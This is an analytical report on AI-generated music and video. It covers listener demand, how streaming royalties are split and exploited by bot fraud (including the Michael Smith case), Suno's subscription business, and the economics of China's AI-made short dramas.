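The Ankler, an entertainment industry publication, argued in August 2026 that AI songs "aren't landing with consumers", citing Apple's figures. A counterargument is that people can't choose music they never come across. Deezer hides AI tracks from its recommendations. Since mid-September 2026, Spotify's recommendations have also excluded artists it labels as AI Personas by default, unless a listener follows them (Music Business Worldwide, *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge*). Spotify has also removed 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from its recommendations this year, according to *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026).

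During the months that Wu and colleagues studied, Spotify did not yet have a general rule against recommending AI music, but AI tracks still earned only about 0.3% of royalties. Deezer did have such a rule, and genuine listening there was probably about as low. If exclusion from recommendations were the main obstacle, AI music should have done much better on Spotify than on Deezer.

The comparison isn't perfect, because Spotify's system rarely led people to AI songs even without a rule. AI tracks made up 5.1% of the catalogue but only 1.2% of the recommendation network the researchers mapped, and 84% of the human-made tracks in that network never led to an AI one. Recommendations depend on what people play and skip, so low demand may be a cause of the few recommendations as much as a result of them.

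AI artists also seem worse at keeping an audience. After a human musician's first big hit, the median number of daily plays for their later songs was 16 times that for their earlier ones, compared with five times for AI musicians. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers defined a hit as the top 1% within each group, and the top 1% of AI songs have far fewer plays than the top 1% of human-made songs. A smaller hit would probably win fewer followers whoever made it.

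The claim that AI music is still young has more support. Generators couldn't produce convincing full-length songs until early 2024, so AI songs have had little time to become old favourites, and one in ten modest new successes is a lot for a two-year-old technology. But AI music's share of listening hasn't clearly grown with supply. Deezer put it at 1–3% of streams in both January and October 2026, while the number of AI tracks it had detected since 2025 roughly tripled, to more than 42 million by August. That range includes streams by bots and is wide enough that it could hide real growth.

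Listeners have shown little interest in most AI songs, but they have taken to a few, often without knowing the songs were AI-generated. Demand will be harder to measure from autumn 2026, because a low share on Spotify will partly reflect Spotify's own rule, and Tidal will have no such songs to count. A more direct test may come in early 2027, when Spotify reportedly plans to launch a tool for making AI covers and remixes of existing songs. It is considering charging $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). Luminate found that people were especially negative about new AI songs in the style of existing artists, and Schomer expects this to make such features hard to sell.

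## How do AI tracks draw money from the streaming royalty pool?

AI-made songs earned roughly 0.3% of Spotify's royalties in early 2026, and most of that money would otherwise have gone to other musicians. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee whatever they play, so a new song rarely increases a service's revenue and instead changes how the service divides it.

### Dividing the pool by streams

The large services use the pro rata rule:

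payment to a track = royalty pool × the track's streams ÷ all streams.

An extra play of one track raises the total number of streams, so every other track gets a slightly smaller share of the royalty pool. This happens whether a person or a bot plays the track, and whether a human or AI made it. Other musicians earn less unless the extra plays come with enough new subscription money.

Suppose a service has a royalty pool of $100 million and 25 billion streams, so each stream earns 0.4 cents. Suppose also that AI tracks get 2% of the streams, or 500 million, and that bots generate 85% of those, which is Deezer's highest estimate.

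| What the service does | AI tracks receive | Everyone else receives | A human musician with 1 million streams receives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pays for every stream | $2,000,000 | $98,000,000 | $4,000 |
| Removes the fake plays | $305,000 | $99,695,000 | $4,069 |
| Excludes AI tracks altogether | $0 | $100,000,000 | $4,082 |

Removing the fake plays returns about $1.7 million to everyone else, which gives a musician with a million streams $69 more. Banning AI tracks completely adds only another $0.3 million, or about $12 for that musician.

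The example assumes that bots play only AI tracks, which is far from true. Deezer classed 8% of its streams in 2025 as fraudulent. Even if AI tracks had 3% of streams and 85% of those were fake, these fake streams would account for only 2.55 of the 8 percentage points. Unless Deezer is failing to detect a lot of AI music, more than two-thirds of its fake streams are of other recordings.

### Dividing each subscriber's fee separately

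Under user-centric payment, a service divides each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber plays. Suppose two accounts each pay $10 a month, and the service keeps $3 of each fee and pays out $7. A woman uses one account to play 100 songs, all by the same jazz singer. A bot uses the other to play 900 songs, all from its owner's AI catalogue. Under pro rata payment, the owner receives $12.60 of the $14 pool because the AI songs have 90% of the plays, which leaves a profit of $2.60 after the fee. Under user-centric payment, the owner gets back $7 and loses $3.

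The profit is much larger on a big service. If a million people each played 100 songs a month, the same bot would earn its owner about $63.

*Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) proves that under the user-centric rule, a fraudster cannot earn back more than the fees for the fake subscribers, however many there are. The proof assumes that the fraudster pays those fees, so stolen accounts would weaken the protection. The model does not cover free accounts funded by advertising.

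Compared with pro rata, user-centric payment also shifts money from honest musicians whose fans play music all day to those whose fans listen less. Payments per play vary widely too. Someone who plays one song in a month gives its maker the whole $7, while someone who plays 1,000 songs gives less than a cent for each. Ghosh and colleagues show that any rule that makes bots unprofitable must allow very unequal payments per play.

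One proposed compromise would pay the same rate for every play until an account's plays would send artists more than the account's own fee. Beyond that point, the account's plays would be worth less.

| Rule | Jazz singer | Bot's songs | Bot owner's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pro rata | $1.40 | $12.60 | $2.60 |
| User-centric | $7.00 | $7.00 | –$3.00 |
| Ghosh and colleagues' compromise | $4.00 | $10.00 | $0 |

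Economists disagree about whether to replace pro rata. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023), in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, favour the user-centric rule and say pro rata made sense when services could not divide money by individual users' plays. Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*, defends pro rata. In his model, a bot that plays no more than the average subscriber does no harm, because its fee adds as much to the pool as its plays take out. An artist with a tiny audience profits from bots only if

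plays per bot that escape detection ÷ plays per average subscriber > cost of the bot ÷ part of its fee that reaches the pool.

If a bot costs $11 a month to run, including its $10 subscription, and $7 of that reaches the royalty pool, the bot must play about 1.6 times as much as the average account to break even. A service could therefore make fraud unprofitable by catching every bot that plays more than that. But many real people listen that much, so the service would have to tell them apart from bots.

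Yu also shows that fraud under pro rata cannot grow without limit, because each fake play reduces the value of the others. But the limit can be high. If bots could play ten times the average without detection, and costs stayed the same, his formula would give a limit of nearly 15 fake plays for every real one.

### Why cheap songs help fraudsters

Someone who runs bots to collect royalties is less likely to be noticed if the plays are spread over many songs. A million plays of one song by an unknown artist look suspicious, but 2,000 plays of each of 500 songs look much more ordinary. *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025) describes fraudsters who have switched to playing many songs only a few thousand times each.

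At 0.4 cents a play, 500 songs that get a million plays between them earn $4,000. Generating the songs at eight cents each costs $40. Recording them in a studio at $10,000 each would cost $5 million, so nobody would record them for these royalties.

Fraudsters don't need AI, though. In March 2024 a Danish court sentenced a man to 18 months in prison for data fraud and copyright infringement after he used bots to inflate the plays of 689 tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide.

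### The Michael Smith case

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, started out using bots to play music that people had made. On 20 October 2017 he emailed himself a calculation that prosecutors quote in the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). He had 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 bots, and each bot could play about 636 songs a day:

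52 × 20 × 636 = 661,440 streams a day.

At half a cent each, the streams would earn Smith $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Each bot would bring in around $95 a month, while an ordinary subscription cost about $10. Smith lowered the subscription cost by buying family plans. He paid with debit cards issued to invented employees and routed the bots through different internet addresses so that they would not all appear to be in his house.

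His own catalogue was too small to hide so many plays. In March 2018 a distributor, a company that delivers independent musicians' songs to streaming services, warned him that one song showed signs of streaming abuse. That October he told two associates that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams".

The head of an AI music company then began supplying Smith with songs. Under a contract signed in February 2019, the company would provide 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month, and Smith would pay it $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue from the songs, whichever was greater. At the minimum payment, each song cost him between 20 cents and $2. He gave the files randomly generated titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artist names such as "Calm Baseball". By June 2019 he was reporting 88 million streams and about $110,000 a month, and asking for another 10,000 songs.

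Smith had as many as 10,000 bot accounts. Spreading the plays across his songs made each one inconspicuous. Together, though, his tracks had 80.9 million plays from family plans on YouTube Music in April 2023, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026).

According to the indictment, Smith took more than $10 million, and he boasted of $12 million, but the final figure was $8,091,843.64. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026, and on 6 October Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors had wanted nearly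 four years and that Smith agreed to return the $8 million.

Smith took about $1.2 million a year, while the world's recorded-music streaming revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2024. At that scale, a musician earning $50,000 a year from streaming would lose about $3. Smith's lawyers called the losses "a drop in an ocean" and argued that no individual musician had suffered meaningful harm. But the money still belonged to other people, and the scheme lasted as long as it did partly because the losses were too small for any victim to notice in a royalty statement.

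Estimates of the total damage are much less certain. Morgan Hayduk, whose company Beatdapp sells fraud detection, told McEvoy that the industry was losing at least a billion dollars a year. He based this on AI's 18% share of uploads to Deezer at the time and a value of about $200 million for each percentage point of the market. But tracks earn royalties only when they are streamed, so the estimate should use AI's share of streams. If AI tracks had 1–3% of streams on every service, 85% of those streams were fake and no service filtered them out, the loss would be about $170 million to $510 million a year. A billion dollars is more plausible as an estimate of fraud across all kinds of music, before filtering.

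### What the services' rules do to the money

Tagging a track as AI-generated does not change its royalty rate. The tag may put some listeners off, and it lets a service apply other rules to the track.

Removing AI tracks from recommendations reduces plays by real people but not by bots, which play whatever their owner chooses. In the $100 million example, this rule affects the $0.3 million that AI tracks earn from real listeners but not the $1.7 million from fake plays. Its one use against fraud is to stop bot owners from using fake plays to make a song look popular and get it recommended to real listeners.

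Withholding royalties on fake plays protects other musicians far more, provided the service finds the fakes. In Smith's case, the collective that pays American songwriters their streaming royalties noticed irregularities and withheld his money, according to Novaknown, but the streaming services kept paying him until his indictment in September 2024. Deezer also pays a much lower royalty rate on plays after a user's first 1,000 streams, a limit that one of Smith's bots would have reached on its second day.

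Some services have gone further. Bandcamp had banned AI music by July 2026, The Next Web reported, and Tidal had cut royalties for AI music before announcing its own ban. Deezer said it would delete AI tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for six months. Deleting unplayed tracks saves storage but doesn't redistribute any royalties, because those tracks were earning nothing.

Spotify pays only for tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the past year. The rule stops fraudsters from spreading plays too thinly across tracks, but at 0.4 cents a play, each track needs only $4 worth of plays to qualify. Yu argues that a low threshold does not affect cheats who already exceed it, and that a slightly higher one could backfire by giving them a reason to buy more fake plays to qualify. His model is theoretical and does not cover very high thresholds, which would do more harm to honest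 beginners because most human-made tracks also get few plays.

A distributor can refuse an uploader before the songs reach any streaming service. The distributors in the Smith case banned fake streaming in their contracts, and one told him in October 2018 that it planned to remove all his releases. He dealt with at least two others, and in March 2023 he promised one of them that he would not inflate his streams. A refusal achieves little if the next distributor doesn't know about it. Spotify, SoundCloud, the distributor TuneCore and others formed the Music Fights Fraud Alliance in 2023, partly to coordinate their efforts against fraud.

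Chart rules affect how much publicity AI tracks get. In July 2026, Universal, Sony, Warner and eight other music companies proposed three conditions that a recording made with generative AI must meet to enter official charts (Houghton, 2026, *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards*). The AI tool must be licensed, people must have made a substantial part of the recording, and its plays must be free of manipulation. IFPI will apply these conditions to the charts it runs.

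Australia's ARIA adopted similar tests in August. According to Barnett (2026), in *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist*, ARIA can remove a recording from a past chart, withdraw a sales certification or take back a number-one award. Rights holders can appeal to a committee and then to ARIA's board. An excluded song keeps its royalties but loses cheap advertising, which matters to an act trying to reach new listeners but hardly affects someone running bots.

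### Objections to the rules

Any detector will sometimes flag human-made music as AI-generated. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) explain in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that many AI detectors look for traces that can also occur by chance in human work. Watermarks, which a generator embeds in its output, can offer stronger guarantees against false alarms, but only if the generator's owner cooperates. Deezer receives roughly 90,000 tracks a day that it does not class as AI-generated. If its detector wrongly flagged one human-made track in 1,000, it would mislabel about 90 a day. A musician might lose some listeners because of a wrong label, but a wrongful deletion would end all their income from the track.

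Accusations of fraud can also be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues point out that some people really do play music for most of their waking hours, so an artist with a few devoted fans can resemble one with bots. They also prove that identifying the group of artists who could be gaining most from fake accounts is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. Services still catch plenty of fraud, but they can learn very little from a denial. When his distributor threatened to remove his music, Smith called the accusation "absolutely wrong and crazy" and asked how to appeal, as an innocent musician might.

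The distinction between AI-generated and human-made music is also hard to apply. Of two songs with the same generated backing, a chart may accept only the one sung by a person. Producers can respond by hiring a singer or by leaving off the industry's AI label, which is voluntary. Since an "AI-Generated" label disqualifies a song from the charts, uploaders who use it are at a disadvantage.

Critics can fairly suspect that the established companies that proposed the July chart rules are protecting themselves, because they compete with AI songs for listeners and own many of the recordings that AI developers want to license. By refusing a developer a licence, these companies can help keep songs made with its tool off the charts, even popular ones. Smith's lawyers claimed that major labels and publishers also use artificial streaming, but they were arguing for a lighter sentence, and their claim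 is not evidence.

The suspicion is weaker for rules against fake plays, which also protect AI musicians who have real listeners. In the $100 million example, removing the bots raises the income from real plays of AI songs from $300,000 to $305,000. Deezer's limit on plays per account is part of a payment system that Universal approved, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud leads to prison sentence for Danish man*. But the limit applies to human and AI songs alike, so it also covers fake plays of human-made music, which a ban on AI tracks would not stop.

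## Why do people pay for tools that make music?

In February 2026, the song generator Suno had revenue of $300 million a year. The University of Chicago estimate for January to May implies that AI-generated music was earning about $32 million a year in royalties on Spotify, if those months were typical. Spotify is only one service, but the gap suggests that tools for making AI songs earn much more than the songs do.

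### What a subscription buys

Suno is free to try, but paying customers can make more songs and sell the ones they download. The prices and song credits below come from Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*. The download limits took effect on 3 September 2026.

| Plan | Monthly price | Credits for making songs | Downloads | Commercial use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
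| Free | $0 | 50 a day | 7 in total | No |
| Pro | $8–10 | 2,500 a month | 20 a month | Yes |
| Premier | $24–30 | 10,000 a month | 60 a month | Yes |

The lower prices are for people who pay annually. According to Suno's *Introducing v6* (2026), subscribers also get the company's flagship model, v6, and a less predictable version for experimenting, while free users get a faster, smaller model. Premier includes Suno Studio, an editing program with no download limit.

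Playing and sharing songs within Suno is free and unlimited on every plan, according to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*. Subscribers pay to make songs and take them off the platform, rather than to listen to them.

### Revenue and valuation

Suno had 2 million paying subscribers in February, so its $300 million in revenue works out at $150 per subscriber a year, or $12.50 a month. About one in eight would be on Premier if they all paid monthly prices, and more than one in four if they all paid annual prices. Both estimates assume that the revenue all comes from full-price subscriptions.

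Suno's public figures have barely changed since February. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* still gave the February numbers in September. *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Amy Wu Martin of Menlo Ventures claimed in July that Suno had grown fourfold since her firm led an investment in it in November 2025. She probably didn't mean subscribers, because Suno had reported 1 million around the time of the investment, and Warner Music's chief executive was still telling staff in September 2026 that Suno had "more than 2 million".

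Suno's growth before February is also unclear. The Wall Street Journal put its annual revenue at $200 million in November 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno just raised $250m at a $2.45bn valuation*. But Forbes' *Inside Suno’s $2.5 Billion Bet That AI-Made Music Is Here To Stay* (2026) gives an annual rate of only $100 million in October, or about $8 million that month, and estimates total revenue for 2025 at $150 million. Those two Forbes figures are hard to reconcile. If revenue rose throughout the year, the first ten months brought in at most about $80 million and the last two less than $50 million, which together fall short of $150 million. Forbes' report that Suno's revenue tripled in four months may therefore be wrong.

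In June 2026 investors put more than $400 million into Suno at a valuation of $5.4 billion, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026). That is $2,700 per subscriber, or 18 years of payments at the February rate, so investors must expect a lot of growth. In a presentation to investors described in Blunt Magazine's *Suno Users Create 7 Million Songs Per Day*, Suno forecast $1 billion in revenue by 2028, not counting any income from listening. That would take about 6.7 million subscribers paying $150 a year each.

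Computing is Suno's largest expense, but according to the presentation it has cost only a little over $32 million since January 2024. Suno could therefore make money on fairly cheap subscriptions, although it now has to share revenue with its music industry partners.

### How long subscribers stay

The trade magazine Billboard obtained that presentation, which listed weekly retention of 78% for subscribers and 39% for all users, in autumn 2025. Billboard also reported that only about 25% of subscribers remained after 30 days.

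If 78% of subscribers stayed each week, the share left after 30 days would be

0.78^(30 ÷ 7) ≈ 34%.

Suno would have to keep about 72% each week to end up with 25%. The weekly figure could differ because it includes long-standing subscribers, who are less likely to leave than new ones.

Another possibility is that both figures measure use rather than payment. Suno sells subscriptions by the month or year, so a weekly figure can hardly count cancellations and more likely counts subscribers who return to the app. The 25% may then be the share who opened the app on day 30. Someone who subscribed on a Saturday and made songs only on Saturdays would count as retained every week but not on day 30. A company trying to raise money would also have had little reason to advertise that three-quarters of its customers cancel within a month.

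Cancellations on that scale would also be hard to reconcile with Suno's growth. If it lost 75% of all its subscribers every month, it would have needed about 4.5 million new ones to grow from 1 million to 2 million between November and February. But it could be losing most of its new subscribers while keeping a loyal core. Suppose three-quarters of new subscribers pay for one month and the rest stay for a year. The average subscriber would then pay for 3.75 months, or about $47 in total. Suno would still be earning revenue at a rate of $150 a year per current subscriber, but much of it would come from a steady supply of new customers.

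### Who the customers are

Most of Suno's users seem to make songs for their own enjoyment. In Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, the chief executive says 90% of the people who use Suno on a given day create something, mostly without planning to take it elsewhere. According to the presentation, the core users were mostly men, aged 25 to 34, and people spent about 20 minutes per session. *Suno is now worth $5.4 billion* (Goldman, 2026) reports uses ranging from birthday songs to tributes for people in hospices.

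Upload figures support Shulman's account. Suno's users make about 7 million songs a day, while Deezer receives about 90,000 AI tracks a day from all generators combined. Even if all of those came from Suno, they would be little more than 1% of its output. Many of the other 99% are rejected versions, though, so this doesn't mean that 99% of users are hobbyists.

Users and subscribers may also be quite different groups. More than 100 million people have tried Suno, but the number paying in February was only about 2% of that. Somebody who makes one birthday song a year doesn't need to subscribe, while people who earn money from songs need the commercial rights.

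Working musicians are one such group. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he turns rough ideas into demos with Suno and then finishes the songs with his producers. The number of Premier subscribers, between 250,000 and 560,000 on the estimates above, is not a reliable measure of how many professionals there are, because a musician can make demos on Pro and Premier's large allowance also suits people who produce songs in bulk.

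The research firm Sacra lists YouTubers looking for royalty-free music among Suno's customers, but does not estimate their number. Contrary Research counts 200 million "content creators" worldwide in 2025, 98% of whom used music. These are possible customers, so the figure is little help in estimating how many pay Suno. For someone making videos or advertisements, a subscription replaces the cost of licensing a track or hiring a composer. Their work may have a large paying audience, but that audience comes for the video rather than the music.

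The last group uploads songs to streaming services in the hope of royalties. Suno introduced its download limits partly to make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music", according to its *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026). Before the limits, a subscriber who used the full allowance could make and release a song for about two cents. At the monthly price, each download now costs 50 cents on either plan. That is still less than the average AI track earned on Spotify in five months, which was about $1.50, though most earned nothing. The limits do more to restrict volume, because an uploader who wants 1,000 songs a month would need 50 Pro accounts, at $500, or extra downloads. Unlimited downloads from Studio may offer a way round this.

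Deezer's 90,000 AI tracks a day come to about 2.7 million a month. If each uploader released 20 a month, there would be 135,000 uploaders, equal to about 7% of Suno's subscribers. If each released two, there would be 1.35 million. The number of people paying Suno in the hope of royalties could therefore be small or very large. Deezer's daily count had hardly changed by October, so the limits had not visibly reduced uploads in their first weeks. Uploaders may have stocked up in August or moved to other generators.

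### Paying to make and paying to listen

Shulman argues that making things is becoming a form of entertainment. He compares using Suno to cooking at home, where people enjoy both making the meal and eating it, even though a restaurant could serve them a better one. He also thinks there is more to learn from video games than from streaming services, because games demand attention and effort. Until recently, few people could have this experience with music, since learning an instrument took years. Wu Martin, who makes Suno songs for her son, calls it "single-player creation and consumption".

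On this view, it doesn't matter whether strangers like the songs. Shulman says he made two songs with his five-year-old that "99.999 percent of the planet has no interest in hearing", and that they meant a lot to him. He is right that a song can be worth paying for without an audience, so Suno's revenue can't show that synthetic music has an audience.

Some people at Menlo think making songs will also change how people listen. C.C. Gong, a principal at the firm, wrote that she had moved most of her listening to Suno because she was tired of Spotify's recommendations, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno*. If many subscribers did the same, musicians could lose listeners to songs that never appear on a streaming service. One investor's habits are very weak evidence that this will happen, and 20-minute sessions leave plenty of time for other music.

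The cooking comparison also leaves open how long the pleasure lasts. Shulman said in early 2025 that making music was currently "not really enjoyable" and that he wanted to build something for a billion people, according to 404 Media's *CEO of AI Music Company Says People Don’t Like Making Music*. Suno removes most of the practice and repetition. But getting better at a difficult skill is part of what keeps people playing an instrument or a game for years, and typing prompts may offer less of that. Data on how many subscribers stay beyond a year would help answer the question, but Suno has been selling subscriptions on a large scale for only a short time.

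### Remixes of known artists

Music companies hope to combine the pleasure of making songs with the appeal of existing stars. Spotify's planned tool will let paying subscribers rework songs by artists who have agreed to take part, for example by turning a folk song into a dance track or having a different singer appear to cover it. Universal signed up in May 2026, and Merlin, Kobalt and Believe followed between August and October, Music Business Worldwide reports. Spotify was still negotiating with Sony and Warner in late October.

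Spotify also plans to charge users extra to make remixes with its AI tool, but all users will be able to hear them for free, according to WNYC's *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?*. Royalties from the remixes will go to the original artists. Spotify's co-chief executive Gustav Söderström says that a fan's remix increases an artist's share of the royalty pool, but this is true only if the remix attracts plays that would otherwise have gone to other artists. If fans play it instead of the original, the artist's share stays the same.

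Unlike the royalties on an ordinary AI track, the monthly charge would bring in new money. At $4.50 a month, the middle of the range Spotify is considering, each customer would add $54 a year, so Spotify would need about 5.6 million customers to match Suno's $300 million.

Suno plans something similar and would pay artists who choose to take part. It had not announced a launch date, a price or a formula for paying artists by September, according to The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* (2026). Gatie already lets fans change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno, but he still described earning money from this as a future possibility. Warner's artists and songwriters are due a share of Suno's existing subscription revenue, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026).

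Buyers of these products would be paying mainly for access to the artist. On 2 December Suno began letting everyone, including free users, remix more than 40 holiday songs such as "Jingle Bells" and "Silent Night", according to Suno's *Remix the holiday classics* (2026). Fans can already remix a carol for free and hear a favourite singer through an ordinary streaming subscription, so the extra fee would buy permission to combine the two. Suno blocks requests for songs in the likeness of a known artist, so fans can't get the same thing from its ordinary song generator.

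Artists' reluctance could therefore limit sales more than any weakness in the technology. Music Business Worldwide, citing the Financial Times, reports that current stars have been harder to recruit for Spotify's tool than some veteran acts. If the tool launches without the current stars and sells poorly, it will be hard to tell whether fans dislike AI remixes or just couldn't find the artists they wanted.

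## How did AI-made short dramas win a mass audience in China?

AI-made songs account for less than 1% of listening on the services that publish figures. AI-made short dramas have done much better in China, where they may bring in about a third of the short-drama industry's revenue. That industry already earns more than the country's cinemas. The AI-made dramas reached viewers through phone apps that had hundreds of millions of users and had mostly stopped charging them.

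### From paying per episode to watching advertisements

Short dramas took off in China in 2022 as pay-per-episode live-action serials about revenge, romance and sudden changes of fortune. By 2025 viewers were spending less because so many plots were alike, while producers' marketing costs had soared, according to Caixin's *Micro Drama Platforms Knock Down Paywalls as Viewers Lose Interest* (2025).

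Hongguo, an app that ByteDance launched in 2023, lets people unlock episodes by watching ads and gives them coins as rewards. ByteDance had already tried this model in its novel app, Fanqie. By December 2024 free short dramas had overtaken paid ones in market share. In June 2025 Hongguo had 212 million monthly users, more than Youku, Alibaba's long-established video service.

The data company DataEye estimates that short dramas brought in about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) in 2025, nearly twice China's cinema takings. DataEye研究院's *2025年微短剧行业数据报告* divides the market roughly as follows:

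| Part of the 2025 market | Billion yuan | Who pays |
|---|---:|---|
| Free live-action dramas | 53 | Advertisers, and platforms investing in dramas |
| Paid live-action dramas | About 27 | Viewers |
| Animated dramas, many of them AI-made | Nearly 20 | No split available |

The 27 billion is the remainder after subtracting the other two figures. Viewers therefore paid for about a third of the live-action market, and advertisers and platforms paid for the rest. There is no such breakdown for AI dramas in 2026, but two of their main outlets, Hongguo and ByteDance's video app Douyin, show them free with advertisements.

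Under the free model, the platform pays for promotion and gives the producer a base fee plus a share of the advertising revenue, according to the law firm Haiwen & Partners' *Media & Entertainment 2026* (2026). The producer's return depends on how long people watch and how many finish the episodes, whereas under the paid model it was enough for the opening to persuade people to buy. In September 2025, Hongguo announced that it would stop guaranteeing payments for finished dramas, with a few exceptions, according to Caixin's *China’s Micro-Dramas Steal the Show and Momentum Seems Unstoppable* (2025).

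Producers seem to receive a small part of the money. Caixin gives a forecast of 50 billion yuan for Hongguo's 2025 advertising revenue, while DataEye Research Institute puts Hongguo's payments to producers at just over 600 million yuan a month. That is about 7.2 billion yuan a year, or 14% of the advertising revenue. The figures come from different sources, but they roughly agree with the industry's rule of thumb that a drama's maker keeps less than 10 of every 100 yuan.

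### How big are the audience and the market?

China's broadcasting regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration, counted about 550,000 short dramas released in the first ten months of 2026, 17 times the total for 2025, according to the state news agency Xinhua. Most of the figures for output and audience come from officials through state media. The revenue and break-even figures come from DataEye, a private company, although Xinhua also reports them.

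Output has probably grown much less than seventeenfold. The regulator's comparison implies about 32,000 releases in 2025, but the DataEye Research Institute counted 185,000 new short dramas that year on Douyin alone. The official count for 2025 must have left out most of the small titles. If releases continue at the pace of the first ten months, the total for 2026 will be about 660,000, or 3.6 times DataEye's 2025 count for Douyin.

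Estimates of the audience differ too. Xinhua's figure of at least 600 million viewers for AI short dramas matches DataEye's estimate for the first half of 2026, up from 120 million in 2025 (罗, 2026, *上半年国内AI剧漫剧用户规模破6亿 爆款内容向中小微工作室转移*). The regulator says short dramas of all kinds have more than 800 million users, according to the state newspaper Global Times (Chen, 2026, *China’s micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan*). But the research firm eMarketer forecasts only 354 million viewers for all short dramas in 2026 (Cheung, *5 Charts on Microdramas in China*). Part of the gap may come from differences in how often someone has to watch to count as a viewer.

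Even by the lowest estimate, AI-made short dramas have a mass audience. Hongguo alone had 168 million daily users in July, twice as many as a year earlier, though many of them were watching live-action dramas.

DataEye estimates that AI short dramas brought in more than 22 billion yuan ($3.3 billion) from January to May 2026 and forecasts 40 billion for the year. For both figures to hold, average monthly revenue would have to fall from about 4.4 billion yuan to about 2.6 billion for the rest of the year, so either DataEye expects a slump or its forecast is too low. If DataEye counts AI dramas the way it counts free live-action ones, the total also includes platforms' own investment, which did not come from an audience.

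### Did AI really make 94% of them?

The regulator says that AI made more than 94% of the 550,000 dramas, but quarterly counts from the industry's official association, the China Netcasting Services Association, contradict this. 闫 reports the counts in Beijing Review, a state magazine.

| Period | Releases | AI-made | Live-action | AI share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January–March (association) | 128,000 | 122,000 | 6,000 | 95% |
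| April–June (association) | 239,000 | 153,000 | 86,000 | 64% |
| January–October (regulator) | 550,000 | At least 517,000 | At most 33,000 | Over 94% |

The number of live-action dramas released over ten months can't be lower than the number released in three of those months. Even if every drama released from July to October was AI-made, the AI share for the ten months would be only 83% on the association's figures.

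The 86,000 figure is correct. 中国新闻网's *微短剧二季度成绩单* (2026) reports that the association's second-quarter guide describes a strong recovery in live-action drama, to nearly 40% of releases. In the state newspaper Guangming Daily, 王 puts AI's share for that quarter at just over 60%.

The two figures may differ because many producers now combine filmed actors with AI. The regulator may count these dramas as AI-made while the association counts them as live-action, but neither has explained the difference. A separate count by the data company MoonFox (月狐数据) supports the lower figure. AI dramas with realistic human characters made up 70.6% of new titles on Douyin in the second quarter, according to its *2026年Q2移动互联网 行业数据研究报告* (2026). The association says nearly nine in ten AI dramas have such characters, so AI dramas of all kinds would make up just under 80% of new titles on Douyin.

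The 94% figure is probably too high for fully synthetic dramas. If July to October resembled the second quarter, AI made about 71% of the ten-month total. Its share cannot have been more than 83% unless the association's count is wrong.

### How many titles lose money?

DataEye's benchmark for breaking even is 50 million views. Only 1.3% of AI short dramas reach it, and Xinhua concludes that the rest lose money.

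Huang Qiang of Kunlun Tech gave an even lower count of successes, telling a Beijing conference in November that about 2,450 of the 490,000 short dramas released in the first nine months of 2026, or 0.5%, had become hits, Xinhua reports. He may have meant dramas with over 100 million views, because 钛媒体's *对话《持械入宋》主创* reports that a similar share, 0.48% of 221,900 AI dramas, had passed that mark. An earlier industry report found that the share had fallen from 0.18% in December 2025 to 0.117% in February 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *AI短剧的下一个风口，是孵化原生AI演员？* (2026).

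The claim that 98.7% lose money is too precise, because a single threshold can't apply to dramas with such different costs. According to the headline of DoNews's column on AI dramas, one earned 390,000 yuan from 160 million plays, or about 24 yuan per 10,000. At that rate, 50 million views would bring in about 122,000 yuan, roughly the cost of 100 minutes of premium AI drama. But the cheapest animated drama in the cost comparison cost only about 1,700 yuan, which 700,000 views would cover. Some of the 98.7% must therefore be small successes. Most of them probably do lose money, since a title without viewers can't recover even a small computing bill.

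### What a hit must earn

Suppose a studio makes 100 dramas at 100,000 yuan each, a total of 10 million yuan. If 1.3% become hits, the studio can expect 1.3 of them. If the other dramas earn nothing, each hit must earn

10,000,000 ÷ 1.3 = 7.7 million yuan,

which is 77 times what it cost to make. The others usually earn something, so a more general version is

income needed per hit = cost per title × [1 − (1 − h) × r] ÷ h,

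where h is the share of titles that become hits and r is the share of their cost that the other titles recover.

| Share of cost the other titles recover | Needed per hit if 1.3% are hits | Needed per hit if 0.5% are hits |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 7.7 million yuan | 20 million yuan |
| 20% | 6.2 million yuan | 16 million yuan |
| 50% | 3.9 million yuan | 10 million yuan |
| 80% | 1.6 million yuan | 4.1 million yuan |

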